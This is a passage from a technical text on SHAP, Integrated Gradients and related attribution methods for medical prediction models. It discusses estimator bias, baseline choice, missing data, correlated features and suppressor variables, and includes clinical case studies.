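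The estimates vary from run to run because the subsets are random. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares KernelSHAP with other sampling methods on tree-based models, for which Shapley values can be computed exactly. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each subset with its complement converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that estimate one feature at a time did better, probably because they can take more samples for the features whose contributions vary most. Adding 100 irrelevant features to the smallest dataset slowed convergence, but these adaptive methods slowed least. The same may happen with medical records that contain hundreds of mostly irrelevant codes.

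Completeness cannot be used to check for sampling error in KernelSHAP, because the method forces the attributions to sum to the right total even when it has used far too few samples. Software can instead estimate the standard deviation of each attribution and stop sampling when the largest falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues warn that two features may still swap ranks after that. If lactate has an attribution of +6.1 and age +5.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, their order is uncertain because the gap between them is smaller than either standard deviation.

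### DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

DeepLIFT, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), avoids sampling subsets by using the network's layers. It runs the network on the baseline and on the patient, and records how much every internal unit changes. It then works backwards from the output, computing a multiplier for each unit, which is the contribution of the unit's change to the change in output, divided by the unit's change. A multiplier resembles a gradient but covers the whole distance from baseline to patient.

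In a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For a ReLU or another non-linear step with one input, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. A feature's overall multiplier is the product of the multipliers along each route from the feature to the network's output, summed over all routes. Its attribution is this multiplier times the feature's change from the baseline. In the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from a baseline of 0 to 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is 1/2. The −1 weights before and after the ReLU cancel, so x's multiplier is also 1/2, and a single backward pass gives x the full attribution of 1/2 × 2 = 1.

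On the minimum, Rescale gives 1 and 0, as IG does. Shrikumar and colleagues considered this misleading and added a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates the positive and negative influences on a non-linear step and computes Shapley values for these two groups. In the small network for the minimum, ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the two measurements have opposite effects on the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁). RevealCancel credits x₂ with +2.5 and x₁ with −0.5 for the change in that unit, and the final attributions are 1/2 each.

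The same weakness appeared in a trained network. Shrikumar and colleagues simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted short patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences that contained both patterns. IG and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total attribution of zero or less, even though the answer depended on it, while DeepLIFT with RevealCancel never did. However, using RevealCancel in every layer produced noisier attributions than using Rescale in the early, pattern-detecting layers and RevealCancel in the later ones.

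Deep SHAP adapts DeepLIFT to estimate SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee's version uses the average of the background set as the single reference and derives the multipliers from the Shapley values of each small component of the network. Later versions run DeepLIFT with each background patient as the reference and average the results, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes.

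For a fixed background set, Deep SHAP has no sampling error and gives the same attributions every time. Its error is a bias that more computation does not remove, so identical results from repeated runs are not evidence that the attributions are close to the Shapley values. If the software draws a small background set at random, the attributions can change with each new draw.

Chen and colleagues know of no method tailored to ordinary deep networks that estimates Shapley values without bias. Tree-based models have a fast, exact algorithm, so a hospital that compares SHAP charts from a tree-based model and a neural network may be comparing exact values with approximations. DASP, an alternative for deep networks, had less bias than DeepLIFT in its developers' tests but can need as many runs as the square of the number of features. ShapNets make the calculation easier by restricting the network's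 design, usually to units with two to four inputs, but this somewhat reduces predictive performance.

### Why the wiring of the network matters

The networks f and g in the discussion of implementation invariance compute the same function, but DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 and −0.5 to the two features in f, and 2 and −1 in g. The difference comes from a threshold of 1 that the first feature must exceed.

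In f, the last unit applies the threshold after the two features are combined. As the network's input goes from (0, 0) to (3, 1), that unit's input rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but its output rises by only 1. Rescale therefore halves the features' contributions, from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the threshold applies only to the first feature, so it reduces that feature's contribution from 3 to 2 and leaves the second's at −1. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because they depend only on the networks' outputs.

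Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule, which holds for gradients but not in general for ratios of finite changes. The ratios multiply correctly along a chain of one-input steps because each intermediate change cancels. This can fail when several features enter one unit, which happens in every layer of a deep network.

Deep SHAP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃, with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. Deep SHAP gives half of the output to x₃ and a quarter each to x₁ and x₂. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets the half instead. Sundararajan and Najmi use this example to argue that working layer by layer destroys the guarantees of the Shapley properties. The same problem occurs with standard network components. A network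 can compute min(x₁, x₂) as −max(−x₁, −x₂) with a max-pooling unit, which outputs its largest input, or as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the same input values and baseline, Deep SHAP solves the max-pooling unit exactly and assigns 1/2 to each input, but for the ReLU version it assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, wanted to remove the arbitrary choice of one baseline from IG. Averaging IG over a whole background set would do so, but with 100 patients and 200 steps each it takes 20,000 gradients. They rewrote the double average as a single expectation:

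EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

Here x′ is a random member of the background set and α is a random number between 0 and 1. To estimate the expectation, the software draws one background patient and one position on the line from that patient to the patient being explained. It computes the gradient there and multiplies it by the difference between the two patients, then repeats this with new draws and averages the results. Each draw requires one gradient computation, however large the background set is.

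Random positions are less efficient than evenly spaced ones when there is only one baseline. For the saturated one-input network at x = 2, each draw returns either 2 or 0, so the average of 200 draws has a standard deviation of about 0.07 around the true value of 1. Ordinary IG was off by 0.04 with 25 steps. The advantage of random sampling is that each draw uses a new background patient as well as a new position.

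Erion and colleagues found that one draw per patient was enough when they used the method to guide a network's training, because the errors averaged out over many patients. The errors in a single patient's chart don't average out this way, and the researchers used 100 draws for their own image maps. Completeness holds only for the exact expectation, so a gap between the sum of the bars and the expected total suggests that the software took too few draws.

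### Training a second network to explain the first

All these procedures start from scratch for each patient. Amortised estimators do most of the computation in advance by training a second network, the explainer, to output an attribution for each feature in a patient's record. FastSHAP, the example Chen and colleagues describe, uses KernelSHAP's regression as its training objective. In each training step, the software picks a patient and a random subset of features, adds up the explainer's attributions for that subset and compares the sum with the change the subset produces in the clinical model's output. It then adjusts the explainer's weights to reduce the squared difference.

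Training the explainer uses no correct Shapley values, but a perfect explainer would still output exact values because they minimise the error over all subsets. After training, one pass through the explainer produces a chart. This is useful for images, where each run of the original network takes a lot of computation.

In practice, a trained explainer is imperfect, and retraining it from a different random start gives somewhat different attributions. The explainer draws no samples when it explains a prediction, so a doubtful explanation can't be improved by drawing more. Its errors will probably be largest for patients unlike those in its training data, who may be the ones whose predictions most need explaining. FastSHAP also corrects any error in the sum of the attributions by spreading it evenly over the features. This brings the attributions closer to the true values overall, but a correct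 sum does not guarantee that each attribution is correct.

### Different answers under one name

Suppose the background set for the minimum contains two patients, (0, 0) and (0, 2). With (0, 0) as the baseline, the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. With (0, 2), they are 1 and 0, because the second measurement is already high enough that switching on the first raises the score from 0 to 1 in either order. The exact SHAP values are the averages, 0.75 and 0.25. Expected gradients gives 1 and 0, because the first measurement is smaller than the second along the whole line from each baseline to the patient being explained.

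| Procedure, applied to the ReLU network for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | Baseline (0, 0) | Background set {(0, 0), (0, 2)} |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values, or KernelSHAP with all subsets | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale, averaged over the set | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel, averaged over the set | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Expected gradients | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

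Every row satisfies completeness, and the rows would still differ with more samples. A paper could call any of these numbers SHAP values. Since SHAP's GradientExplainer computes expected gradients, two hospitals could explain the same prediction using the same background set but different explainers from the SHAP package, and one would report that the second measurement contributed nothing.

Expected gradients and exact SHAP values are equal for some functions. In a linear model, both give each feature its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the background average. They are also equal when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, because no feature's effect depends on the others.

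IG also matches the Shapley values for some functions in which features interact. If the output is a straight-line function of each feature whenever the others stay fixed, as x₁x₂x₃ is, it can be written as a sum of products of the features' differences from the baseline. Both methods give each factor 1/k of a product of k differences. IG does so along its straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values do so because, when features are switched on one at a time, the product stays at zero until its last factor is switched on, and each factor is equally likely to be last. The methods also agree on sums of such functions and single-feature curves. They disagree on x₁²x₂, which IG divides 2/3 to 1/3 and the Shapley values divide equally.

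The agreement requires using the same output and background set, taking enough samples, and filling in absent features without regard to the known ones. The function must also have the required form throughout the region between the patient and each background patient. A logistic regression meets this condition on the logit scale but generally not on the probability scale. A deep ReLU network bends in many places where features combine, so there is no reason to expect exact agreement. Chen and colleagues recommend that any analysis report its feature-removal method, baselines and estimator, and discuss convergence if the estimator uses sampling.

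### Grouping samples and pixels

Signals and images often have too many inputs to treat each one as a feature, so analysts group the inputs and switch each group on or off as a single feature. Cutting a ten-second ECG into ten one-second windows, each covering all twelve leads, reduces 60,000 features to ten. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, few enough to compute every one. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels cut into squares of 32 by 32 has 49 regions, which still require sampling, but far less than individual pixels would. Software can also divide an image into superpixels, which are regions that follow its visible edges.

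The group's attribution is easier to read, but it may not equal the sum of its members' Shapley values. In the product x₁x₂x₃, each feature gets 1/3 of the credit, so the first two get 2/3 in total. If an analyst merges those two into one group, the group gets only 1/2. Window length and region boundaries can therefore change how much credit a heartbeat or a patch of lung receives, even with no sampling error. IG avoids this problem because its attributions over a window have the same sum however the analyst later divides the signal.

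SHAP's PartitionExplainer uses the Owen value, which divides the credit first among groups of features and then within each group. For the product, it gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the first two features form a group. Deep SHAP produced the same numbers when the network multiplied those two first, but with PartitionExplainer the analyst chooses the grouping and can report it. L-Shapley keeps single pixels or samples as features but considers only combinations with their neighbours. This reduces computation but introduces bias, because it leaves out interactions between distant parts of the input, such as two heartbeats several seconds apart.

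## What the patient is compared with

An attribution explains the difference between a model's output for a patient and its output for a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the attribution. Suppose a model computes a risk score as min(x₁, x₂) from two measurements, and a patient's values are (1, 3), which give a score of 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients (IG) attributes 1 to the first measurement and 0 to the second. If the baseline is instead a patient at (1, 0), who shares the first abnormality, IG attributes 0 to the first measurement, because it is the same in both patients, and 1 to the second. Shapley values are also 0 and 1 with this baseline. With a sicker patient at (2, 3) as the baseline, the score falls from 2 to 1, and both methods attribute −1 to the first measurement.

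All of these attributions are correct, but a doctor who doesn't know the baseline can't tell which comparison the chart is making.

### Baselines used in medicine

Because IG multiplies by the difference between the patient and the baseline, each of the usual baselines hides whatever it shares with the patient.

For images, the traditional baseline is a black image. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) mentions its use for diabetic eye disease but rejects it for skin cancer, because melanomas are dark and so hardly differ from the baseline and get almost no attribution. The paper uses random noise instead, including noise centred on the patient's own image. This avoids the problem with dark lesions, but IG multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline, and that difference is then random.

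A black baseline also fails when the disease consists of something missing. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where low values mean that the normal contractions are absent, so a baseline of zeros matches the abnormality. A flat ECG baseline has a similar drawback in atrial fibrillation. The small P wave before each heartbeat disappears and the trace stays close to zero where the wave should be, so IG can attribute little to that stretch. A blurred copy of an image loses edges and fine texture but keeps broad areas of brightness, so a large, even shadow on a lung may look much the same in both versions and be missing from the map.

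With laboratory values, developers usually subtract the training mean and divide by the standard deviation. A baseline of zeros then represents the average patient, although a reader might take it to mean "no abnormality". *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) chooses the average for prostate cancer because no patient has features that contain no information. With this baseline, a feature at its average value gets zero attribution. If the average age in the training data is 70, a 70-year-old's age gets zero, however strongly the network relies on age. The average patient may also be unlike any real patient. If 30% of patients have diabetes, the baseline value for diabetes is 0.3, although each patient either has the diagnosis or doesn't.

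A feature's attribution can change sign depending on whether the patient is compared with healthy people or with other patients on the ward. Suppose a network adds 5 percentage points of risk for each millimole of lactate per litre, and the patient's lactate is 4. Lactate gets +15 points against a healthy person at 1, but −5 against a ward average of 5. A healthy baseline shows how the patient differs from healthy people, including problems the whole ward shares, which a ward baseline hides. If every patient on the ward is on a ventilator, ventilation gets zero against the ward baseline. That may suit a doctor who is deciding whom to see first, but it would mislead one who wants to know why the patient's risk is high.

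Geiger and colleagues wanted an IG baseline that was healthy but otherwise as close as possible to the patient. They used generative models to produce a healthy version of each patient's own image, called a counterfactual, and used that as the baseline. They then measured what share of the attribution fell outside the area marked as diseased in the reference annotations.

| Baseline | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
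|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (black) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| All ones (white) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 random training images, averaged | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 random normal images, averaged | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual from a diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual from an autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

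The rows for 50 images show averaged attributions, as in expected gradients. Restricting the 50 images to normal ones made almost no difference, probably because another person's anatomy differs from the patient's everywhere. The counterfactuals did better, but on chest X-rays at least 85% of the attribution still lay outside the marked area.

These scores measure plausibility, and the counterfactual has an advantage that has little to do with faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the baseline differs from the patient only in the diseased area, IG gives zero everywhere else. This happens regardless of what the network uses, because IG multiplies by the difference between the patient and the baseline. If a network relies on a hospital's metal marker and the generated image keeps the marker, the map won't show it. The researchers also tried removing pixels in order of attribution,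 a common test of faithfulness, but concluded that the test was inconclusive on their images. Even a map confined to the marked diseased area did poorly, either because the networks were using information from elsewhere or because the altered images were too unnatural for the test to work.

For health records, Duell (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Medical Science*, compares the patient with the nearest patient in the dataset whose predicted outcome is different. Both ends of the Integrated Gradients path can then be real patients' records, but a risk factor that the two patients share gets an attribution of zero.

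### Tests that nobody ordered

A laboratory value can be missing because a doctor saw no reason to order the test, so its absence is also information about the patient. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients with severe disease (class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale of physical health) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1).

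A network needs a number in every field, and the developer's way of filling the gap, called imputation, can determine the attribution. Take the network that adds 5 points per millimole of lactate, a baseline at the training mean of 3, and a patient whose lactate nobody measured:

- If the software fills in the mean, lactate gets exactly zero.
- If it fills in a normal value of 1, on the reasoning that doctors test when they are worried, lactate gets −10. The chart then credits the patient with a reassuring result that doesn't exist.
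- If it estimates a lactate of 5 from the patient's low blood pressure, lactate gets +10, although the information came from the blood pressure.

The prediction changes along with the bar, so the bars still add up correctly. A developer can also add a yes-or-no input for whether the laboratory ran the test, so that the doctor's suspicion is shown in a separate bar. Without this input, a network may learn that the fill-in value means nobody ordered the test, and the chart will label that effect "lactate".

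*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that has this problem because it uses 39 blood tests, which hospitals rarely run all at once. A separate network estimates the missing values before the prediction. According to the paper, the prediction network still has partial access to the pattern of testing, and control analyses measure how much this pattern contributes. These controls are necessary because the attributions alone can't separate a patient's biology from the doctors' decisions about testing.

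*Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared several imputation methods and found that a lower prediction error did not necessarily bring the SHAP values closer to the correct ones. It also describes earlier work in which MICE, a method that repeatedly predicts each missing value from the others, gave more stable feature rankings than filling in the mean. Imputed values are also uncertain, and *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) reports that research on the uncertainty of explanations had left this source out. A bar for an unmeasured lactate should therefore have a wider margin of error than one for a measured lactate, and a chart that draws both the same way hides the difference.

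### Removing one of two correlated measurements

Researchers disagree about how SHAP should fill in absent features when features are correlated. Marginal SHAP, which some papers call interventional, draws the absent values from the background set and ignores the patient's other values. Conditional SHAP, which some papers call observational, draws them only from patients who resemble this one in the remaining features. The two versions give the same result when the features are independent.

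Haemoglobin and haematocrit both fall in anaemia. Suppose they are always low together, and half of all patients have low values. Suppose also that a network outputs 1 for low haemoglobin and 0 otherwise, without reading haematocrit. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an abstract version of this example. For a patient with both values low, conditional SHAP gives the two measurements equal attributions, because learning that haematocrit is low reveals that haemoglobin is low too, whereas marginal SHAP gives haematocrit an attribution of zero.

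Now suppose a second network is identical to the first, except that it adds 10 to its output whenever haemoglobin is low and haematocrit is normal. No real patient has this combination, so the two networks make the same prediction for every patient. But marginal SHAP runs each network on artificial records that do have it, so the two networks get very different attributions.

| Network and version of SHAP | Neither value known | Only haemoglobin | Only haematocrit | Both | Attributions |
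|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0 |
| First network, conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Second network, marginal | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 and −2.5 |
| Second network, conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

IG has the same weakness as marginal SHAP. With a baseline where both values are normal, it gives them attributions of 6 and −5 for the second network. Its path changes both values together, but each gradient measures the effect of changing one alone.

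Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version by distinguishing the patient from the numbers entered into the program. Haemoglobin and haematocrit are linked in the patient's blood, but the program has a separate input field for each, and anyone can change one without the other. The inputs cause the output, and the marginal average measures exactly the effect of setting one field, which requires no knowledge of what causes anaemia. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the marginal one as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the correct definition.

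The opposing argument, for conditional SHAP, is based on the impossible patients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises an argument by Aas, Jullum and Løland that a model's behaviour on data it will never encounter can produce implausibly large attributions, like the 3 and −2.5 here. Conditional SHAP is harder to use, though, because someone must first model how all the measurements vary together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious problems.

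Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional SHAP gave some of the credit to body mass index, which the model never received, while marginal SHAP gave it none. Two further experiments each favoured a different version:

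- A model predicted whether borrowers would default. Resetting an applicant's features to their average values, in the order that marginal SHAP ranked them, lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional ranking.
- In data from leukaemia patients, the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 near the top, because it spread credit to relevant genes that the model had passed over in favour of correlated ones.

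The loan result was almost inevitable, because a marginal attribution in a linear model is how much the output changes when that feature is reset to its average. The gene result also weakened when the researchers changed the model. An elastic net, a kind of regression, itself spread the weight among correlated inputs, and the researchers could then use marginal SHAP to find the genes.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use the conditional or the marginal version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports a simulation in which it credits a feature the model does not use, while the marginal version correctly gives that feature zero. One compromise keeps the marginal approach but restricts it to realistic combinations of feature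 values. However, the versions people find clearest may be less realistic. In the user study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a version that draws every absent feature separately, which creates even more impossible records than ordinary marginal SHAP.

The marginal version is better for a doctor who wants to know which inputs a network uses. The conditional version gives the same attributions for any two networks that agree on all real patients, so it cannot show which of two matching measurements a network depends on. That dependence matters in a hospital, because a typing error or a faulty analyser can produce a record with low haemoglobin and normal haematocrit. But a large marginal attribution may come entirely from such records, and the chart doesn't show whether it does. Retraining may also change the attributions, if the new network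 uses haematocrit instead.

### Measurements that only cancel noise

A network can also make real use of a measurement that has nothing to do with the disease. Statisticians call such a measurement a suppressor variable. In the simplest case, which *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) sets out, s is the disease signal and d is an unrelated disturbance:

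x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best possible model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so it relies on both measurements equally, although the second contains no information about the disease.

A patient with disease signal s = 2 and disturbance d = 3 has measurements of 5 and 3. With a baseline of zeros, IG and Shapley values both attribute 5 to the first measurement and −3 to the second. For another patient with the same disease signal but no disturbance, the attributions are 2 and 0, even though the prediction is the same. Conditional SHAP reduces this problem but does not remove it. If s and d vary around zero in the same way, it gives the first patient attributions of 2.25 and −0.25.

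Real measurements seldom cancel this exactly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which only the first measurement carries the signal and both contain correlated noise. The best linear model gives the second measurement, the suppressor, a weight of −c × s₁/s₂ relative to the first, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. The suppressor gets no weight only when c is zero. If the noise in the first measurement is as strong as the signal and c is 0.8, the suppressor's attributions are typically a little over half the size of the first measurement's.

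Their clinical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age, and a chart may show age as a contributor. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a numerical example in which a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test. The result is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The prior probability of diabetes is 15%. If the reading is 125, the probability of diabetes is 99.8% if the patient ate nothing, but less than 0.01% if the patient ate 100 grams of carbohydrate. A good model must therefore treat the breakfast as evidence against diabetes. The Shapley values do the same, so a patient could read the chart as advice to eat more carbohydrate.

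Haufe and colleagues conclude that SHAP and IG are unreliable for most of the purposes people use them for. In their view, a non-zero attribution should at least imply that the feature is statistically associated with the disease, and suppressors violate this condition. An expert who sees a non-zero attribution for an irrelevant measurement might reject a good model. An auditor who sees one for a patient's sex cannot tell whether the network exploits sex or corrects for it. Faithfulness tests do not help, because removing a suppressor does make the predictions worse. Using a simpler model does not help either, because the examples that show the problem are already linear.

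One reply is that the attribution correctly describes the network. Haufe and colleagues observe that in a perfect-cancellation example, changing the suppressor would not affect the output. That holds when the patient changes, because both measurements then change. But if a nurse mistypes only the suppressor, the output changes by the full amount of the error, and a doctor checking the record has good reason to want the explanation to show a bar for it. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) similarly treat whether a function depends on a feature and whether the feature is associated with the outcome as different scientific questions, so the answer to one should not be judged as a poor estimate of the other.

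The proposed condition also excludes features that matter only in combination. Suppose a disease occurs when a patient has exactly one of two gene variants, each of which half the population carries independently. The two variants together determine whether a patient has the disease, but neither is associated with it alone. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) uses this structure to show that the best predictor can depend on a feature that has no association with the outcome by itself. Martin and Haufe concede that judging features one at a time is not enough, but their example, the product of two yes-or-no features, does not show this because each feature is associated with the product.

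The gene example has the same form as the suppressor problem. The data would look identical if the first variant were a reading of the disease and the second variant scrambled that reading. Only causal knowledge can determine whether the second feature works together with the first or merely interferes with it. Martin and Haufe therefore propose a version of Shapley values that takes a causal diagram as an extra input and assigns zero to the carbohydrate in the breakfast example. Doctors seldom have such a diagram for thirty laboratory values. The formula also includes the disease and the measurements but not the network's output, so it cannot show whether a particular network has corrected properly for breakfast.

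## Case reports: what attributions have shown about individual predictions

The examples so far used functions simple enough to check by hand. With a trained network and a real patient, how far readers can trust the published attributions depends largely on how researchers check them.

### Lesions in retinal photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients (IG) to a deep network that grades these photographs, using a black image as the baseline. In their published example, the attributions cluster on a few spots that appear to be lesions. Attributions are positive at the edges of the lesions and negative inside them, so they concluded that the network responds mainly to the boundary.

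The negative interiors may owe as much to the black baseline as to the network, so a doctor who takes them as evidence against the disease could be mistaken. Suppose a network scores a dark spot, such as a small haemorrhage, by subtracting the spot's brightness from that of its surroundings. If the surroundings are at 0.6 and the spot is at 0.2, the score is 0.4. With a black baseline, IG gives the surroundings +0.6 and the spot −0.2, even though the score would be 0 if the spot were as bright as its surroundings. With an evenly lit retina at 0.6 as the baseline, the surroundings get 0 and the spot gets +0.4.

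The only check was to mark the lesions a human could see in the same photograph and confirm that the attributions pointed to them. This is evidence, from one image, that the attributions are plausible.

Li, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Case Study*, got much less orderly maps from another network for the same disease. They used 50 steps and chose a half-grey baseline because their preprocessing made the background of every photograph half-grey. The attributions were scattered, neighbouring pixels often had opposite signs, and the positive and negative pixels covered largely the same areas. Li and colleagues suspected that single pixels were too small to attribute a prediction to, so they attributed it to units in the network's intermediate layers instead and mapped the parts of the image that activated the most influential units. Most of the highlighted areas matched lesions, but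 the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was also highlighted.

The scattered maps may have been faithful, because the network was weak. It graded 75.2% of 53,574 test photographs correctly, but always answering "no disease" would have scored 73.8%. It missed 69% of the photographs that showed disease. Li and colleagues expected lesions to get large positive attributions, and they changed the method when this didn't happen. Choosing a method that way favours maps that look plausible, whether or not they are faithful.

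### A tumour's margin and a region of the brain

In *A CT-based interpretable deep learning signature for predicting PD-L1 expression*, Han, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict from CT scans whether a bladder tumour expresses PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours escape the immune system and that some cancer drugs block. A radiologist outlined each tumour, and the software widened the outline slightly and set every pixel outside it to zero. The team trained the network on 127 patients and tested it on 63 from another hospital, where its AUC was 0.857 (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.932). The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random patient whose tumour expresses PD-L1 above a random patient whose tumour does not, so 0.5 is chance.

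Han and colleagues explained the predictions with GradientExplainer but did not state which background set they used. In the maps, the interior of the tumour was mostly blank, and the positive and negative attributions lay along its margin, especially near the bladder wall. Han and colleagues point out that the margin is where tumours invade and where the immune system responds. A class activation map, a coarser heat map computed from the same network's internal layers, highlighted the same area.

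This biological account is plausible, but nobody tested whether the network responds to the tissue at the margin. Setting the pixels outside the radiologist's outline to zero creates an artificial border, and the network could have learned from the outline's shape. Expected gradients may also favour the margin, because it multiplies gradients by the difference between the patient's image and a background image. If the background set consisted of other patients' cropped tumours, this difference would usually be small in the middle, where both images contain tumour, and often larger near the edge, where one image has tissue and the other has zeros. The margin could then get larger attributions even from a network that weighted all pixels equally. One test would be to fill each outline with uniform grey and run the network again. If the predictions hardly changed, they would not depend much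 on the tissue.

In *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied two attribution methods to one network. Their data came from functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. They recorded 22 channels for 60 seconds while 169 people did a word-finding task. Fifty had schizophrenia, 67 had bipolar disorder and 52 were healthy. The network assigned about 93% of test recordings to the right group.

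The IG baseline was each channel's average over the training data. GradientSHAP, which is expected gradients with a little random noise added to the inputs, used a background set from the training data. Both methods explained the logit, and both gave the highest average attribution to channel 17, over the orbitofrontal cortex behind the forehead.

The agreement between IG and GradientSHAP is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both methods average the same network's gradients along lines that start from typical training data. In one comparison of healthy people and people with bipolar disorder, the difference in channel 20 was statistically significant with IG but narrowly missed significance with GradientSHAP.

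Wang and colleagues computed an attribution for every channel and time point but averaged each channel's attributions over the minute, so a channel that raised the score early and lowered it later could end up near zero. They report mostly group averages, which do little to explain why the network classified a particular person as it did. They also describe the findings as correlational and note that heart rate or breathing may still influence the signals. A large attribution for channel 17 could therefore reflect brain activity or changes in circulation.

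### Diagnosis codes and doctors' ratings

*Clinical Validation of Explainable Deep Learning Model* is unusual in comparing its Deep SHAP attributions for diagnosis codes with the judgement of doctors who had not seen the attributions. The network uses Taiwanese insurance records of 168,693 patients who had a cardiac arrest in hospital to predict death within 30 days. Eight doctors rated the risk of death at each visit for 402 patients, without knowing the outcomes or the network's predictions. The main text does not specify the baseline used for the attributions.

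The researchers then ranked the codes by importance. For the doctors' ranking, they took the share of visits rated high-risk that included a code and subtracted the share of visits rated very low-risk that included it. For the Deep SHAP ranking, they did the same with visits whose diagnosis codes had high or low attributions. Both rankings had the same top five: respiratory failure, sepsis, pneumonia, shock and acute kidney injury. But urinary tract infection ranked 6th for Deep SHAP and 365th for the doctors.

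The researchers suggest that urinary tract infection ranked misleadingly high, at 6th, because it often accompanies pneumonia, respiratory failure and sepsis. Their ranking method could produce this result by itself, because it counts how often a code appears in high-scoring visits. A code can rank high because of the codes listed beside it, even if its own attribution is zero. The 6th place therefore does not show that the code raised the network's predicted risk. One could test this by deleting the code from patients' records and measuring how far the predicted risk fell. The agreement on the top five has the same weakness, and it measures plausibility.

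### COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in a journal in 2021) investigated what such networks had learned. Developers had released instructions rather than trained networks, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, so instead of auditing the published networks, DeGrave's team built a representative one and varied it to produce hundreds more.

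The main network was a DenseNet-121, a design commonly used for X-rays. Its training data combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one US hospital with 408 from an online collection, 312 of which were positive. Many of the online images came from figures in scientific articles. The network could therefore use almost any consistent difference between the two collections as a sign of the disease. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, that this allows a system to "just learn to recognize datasets".

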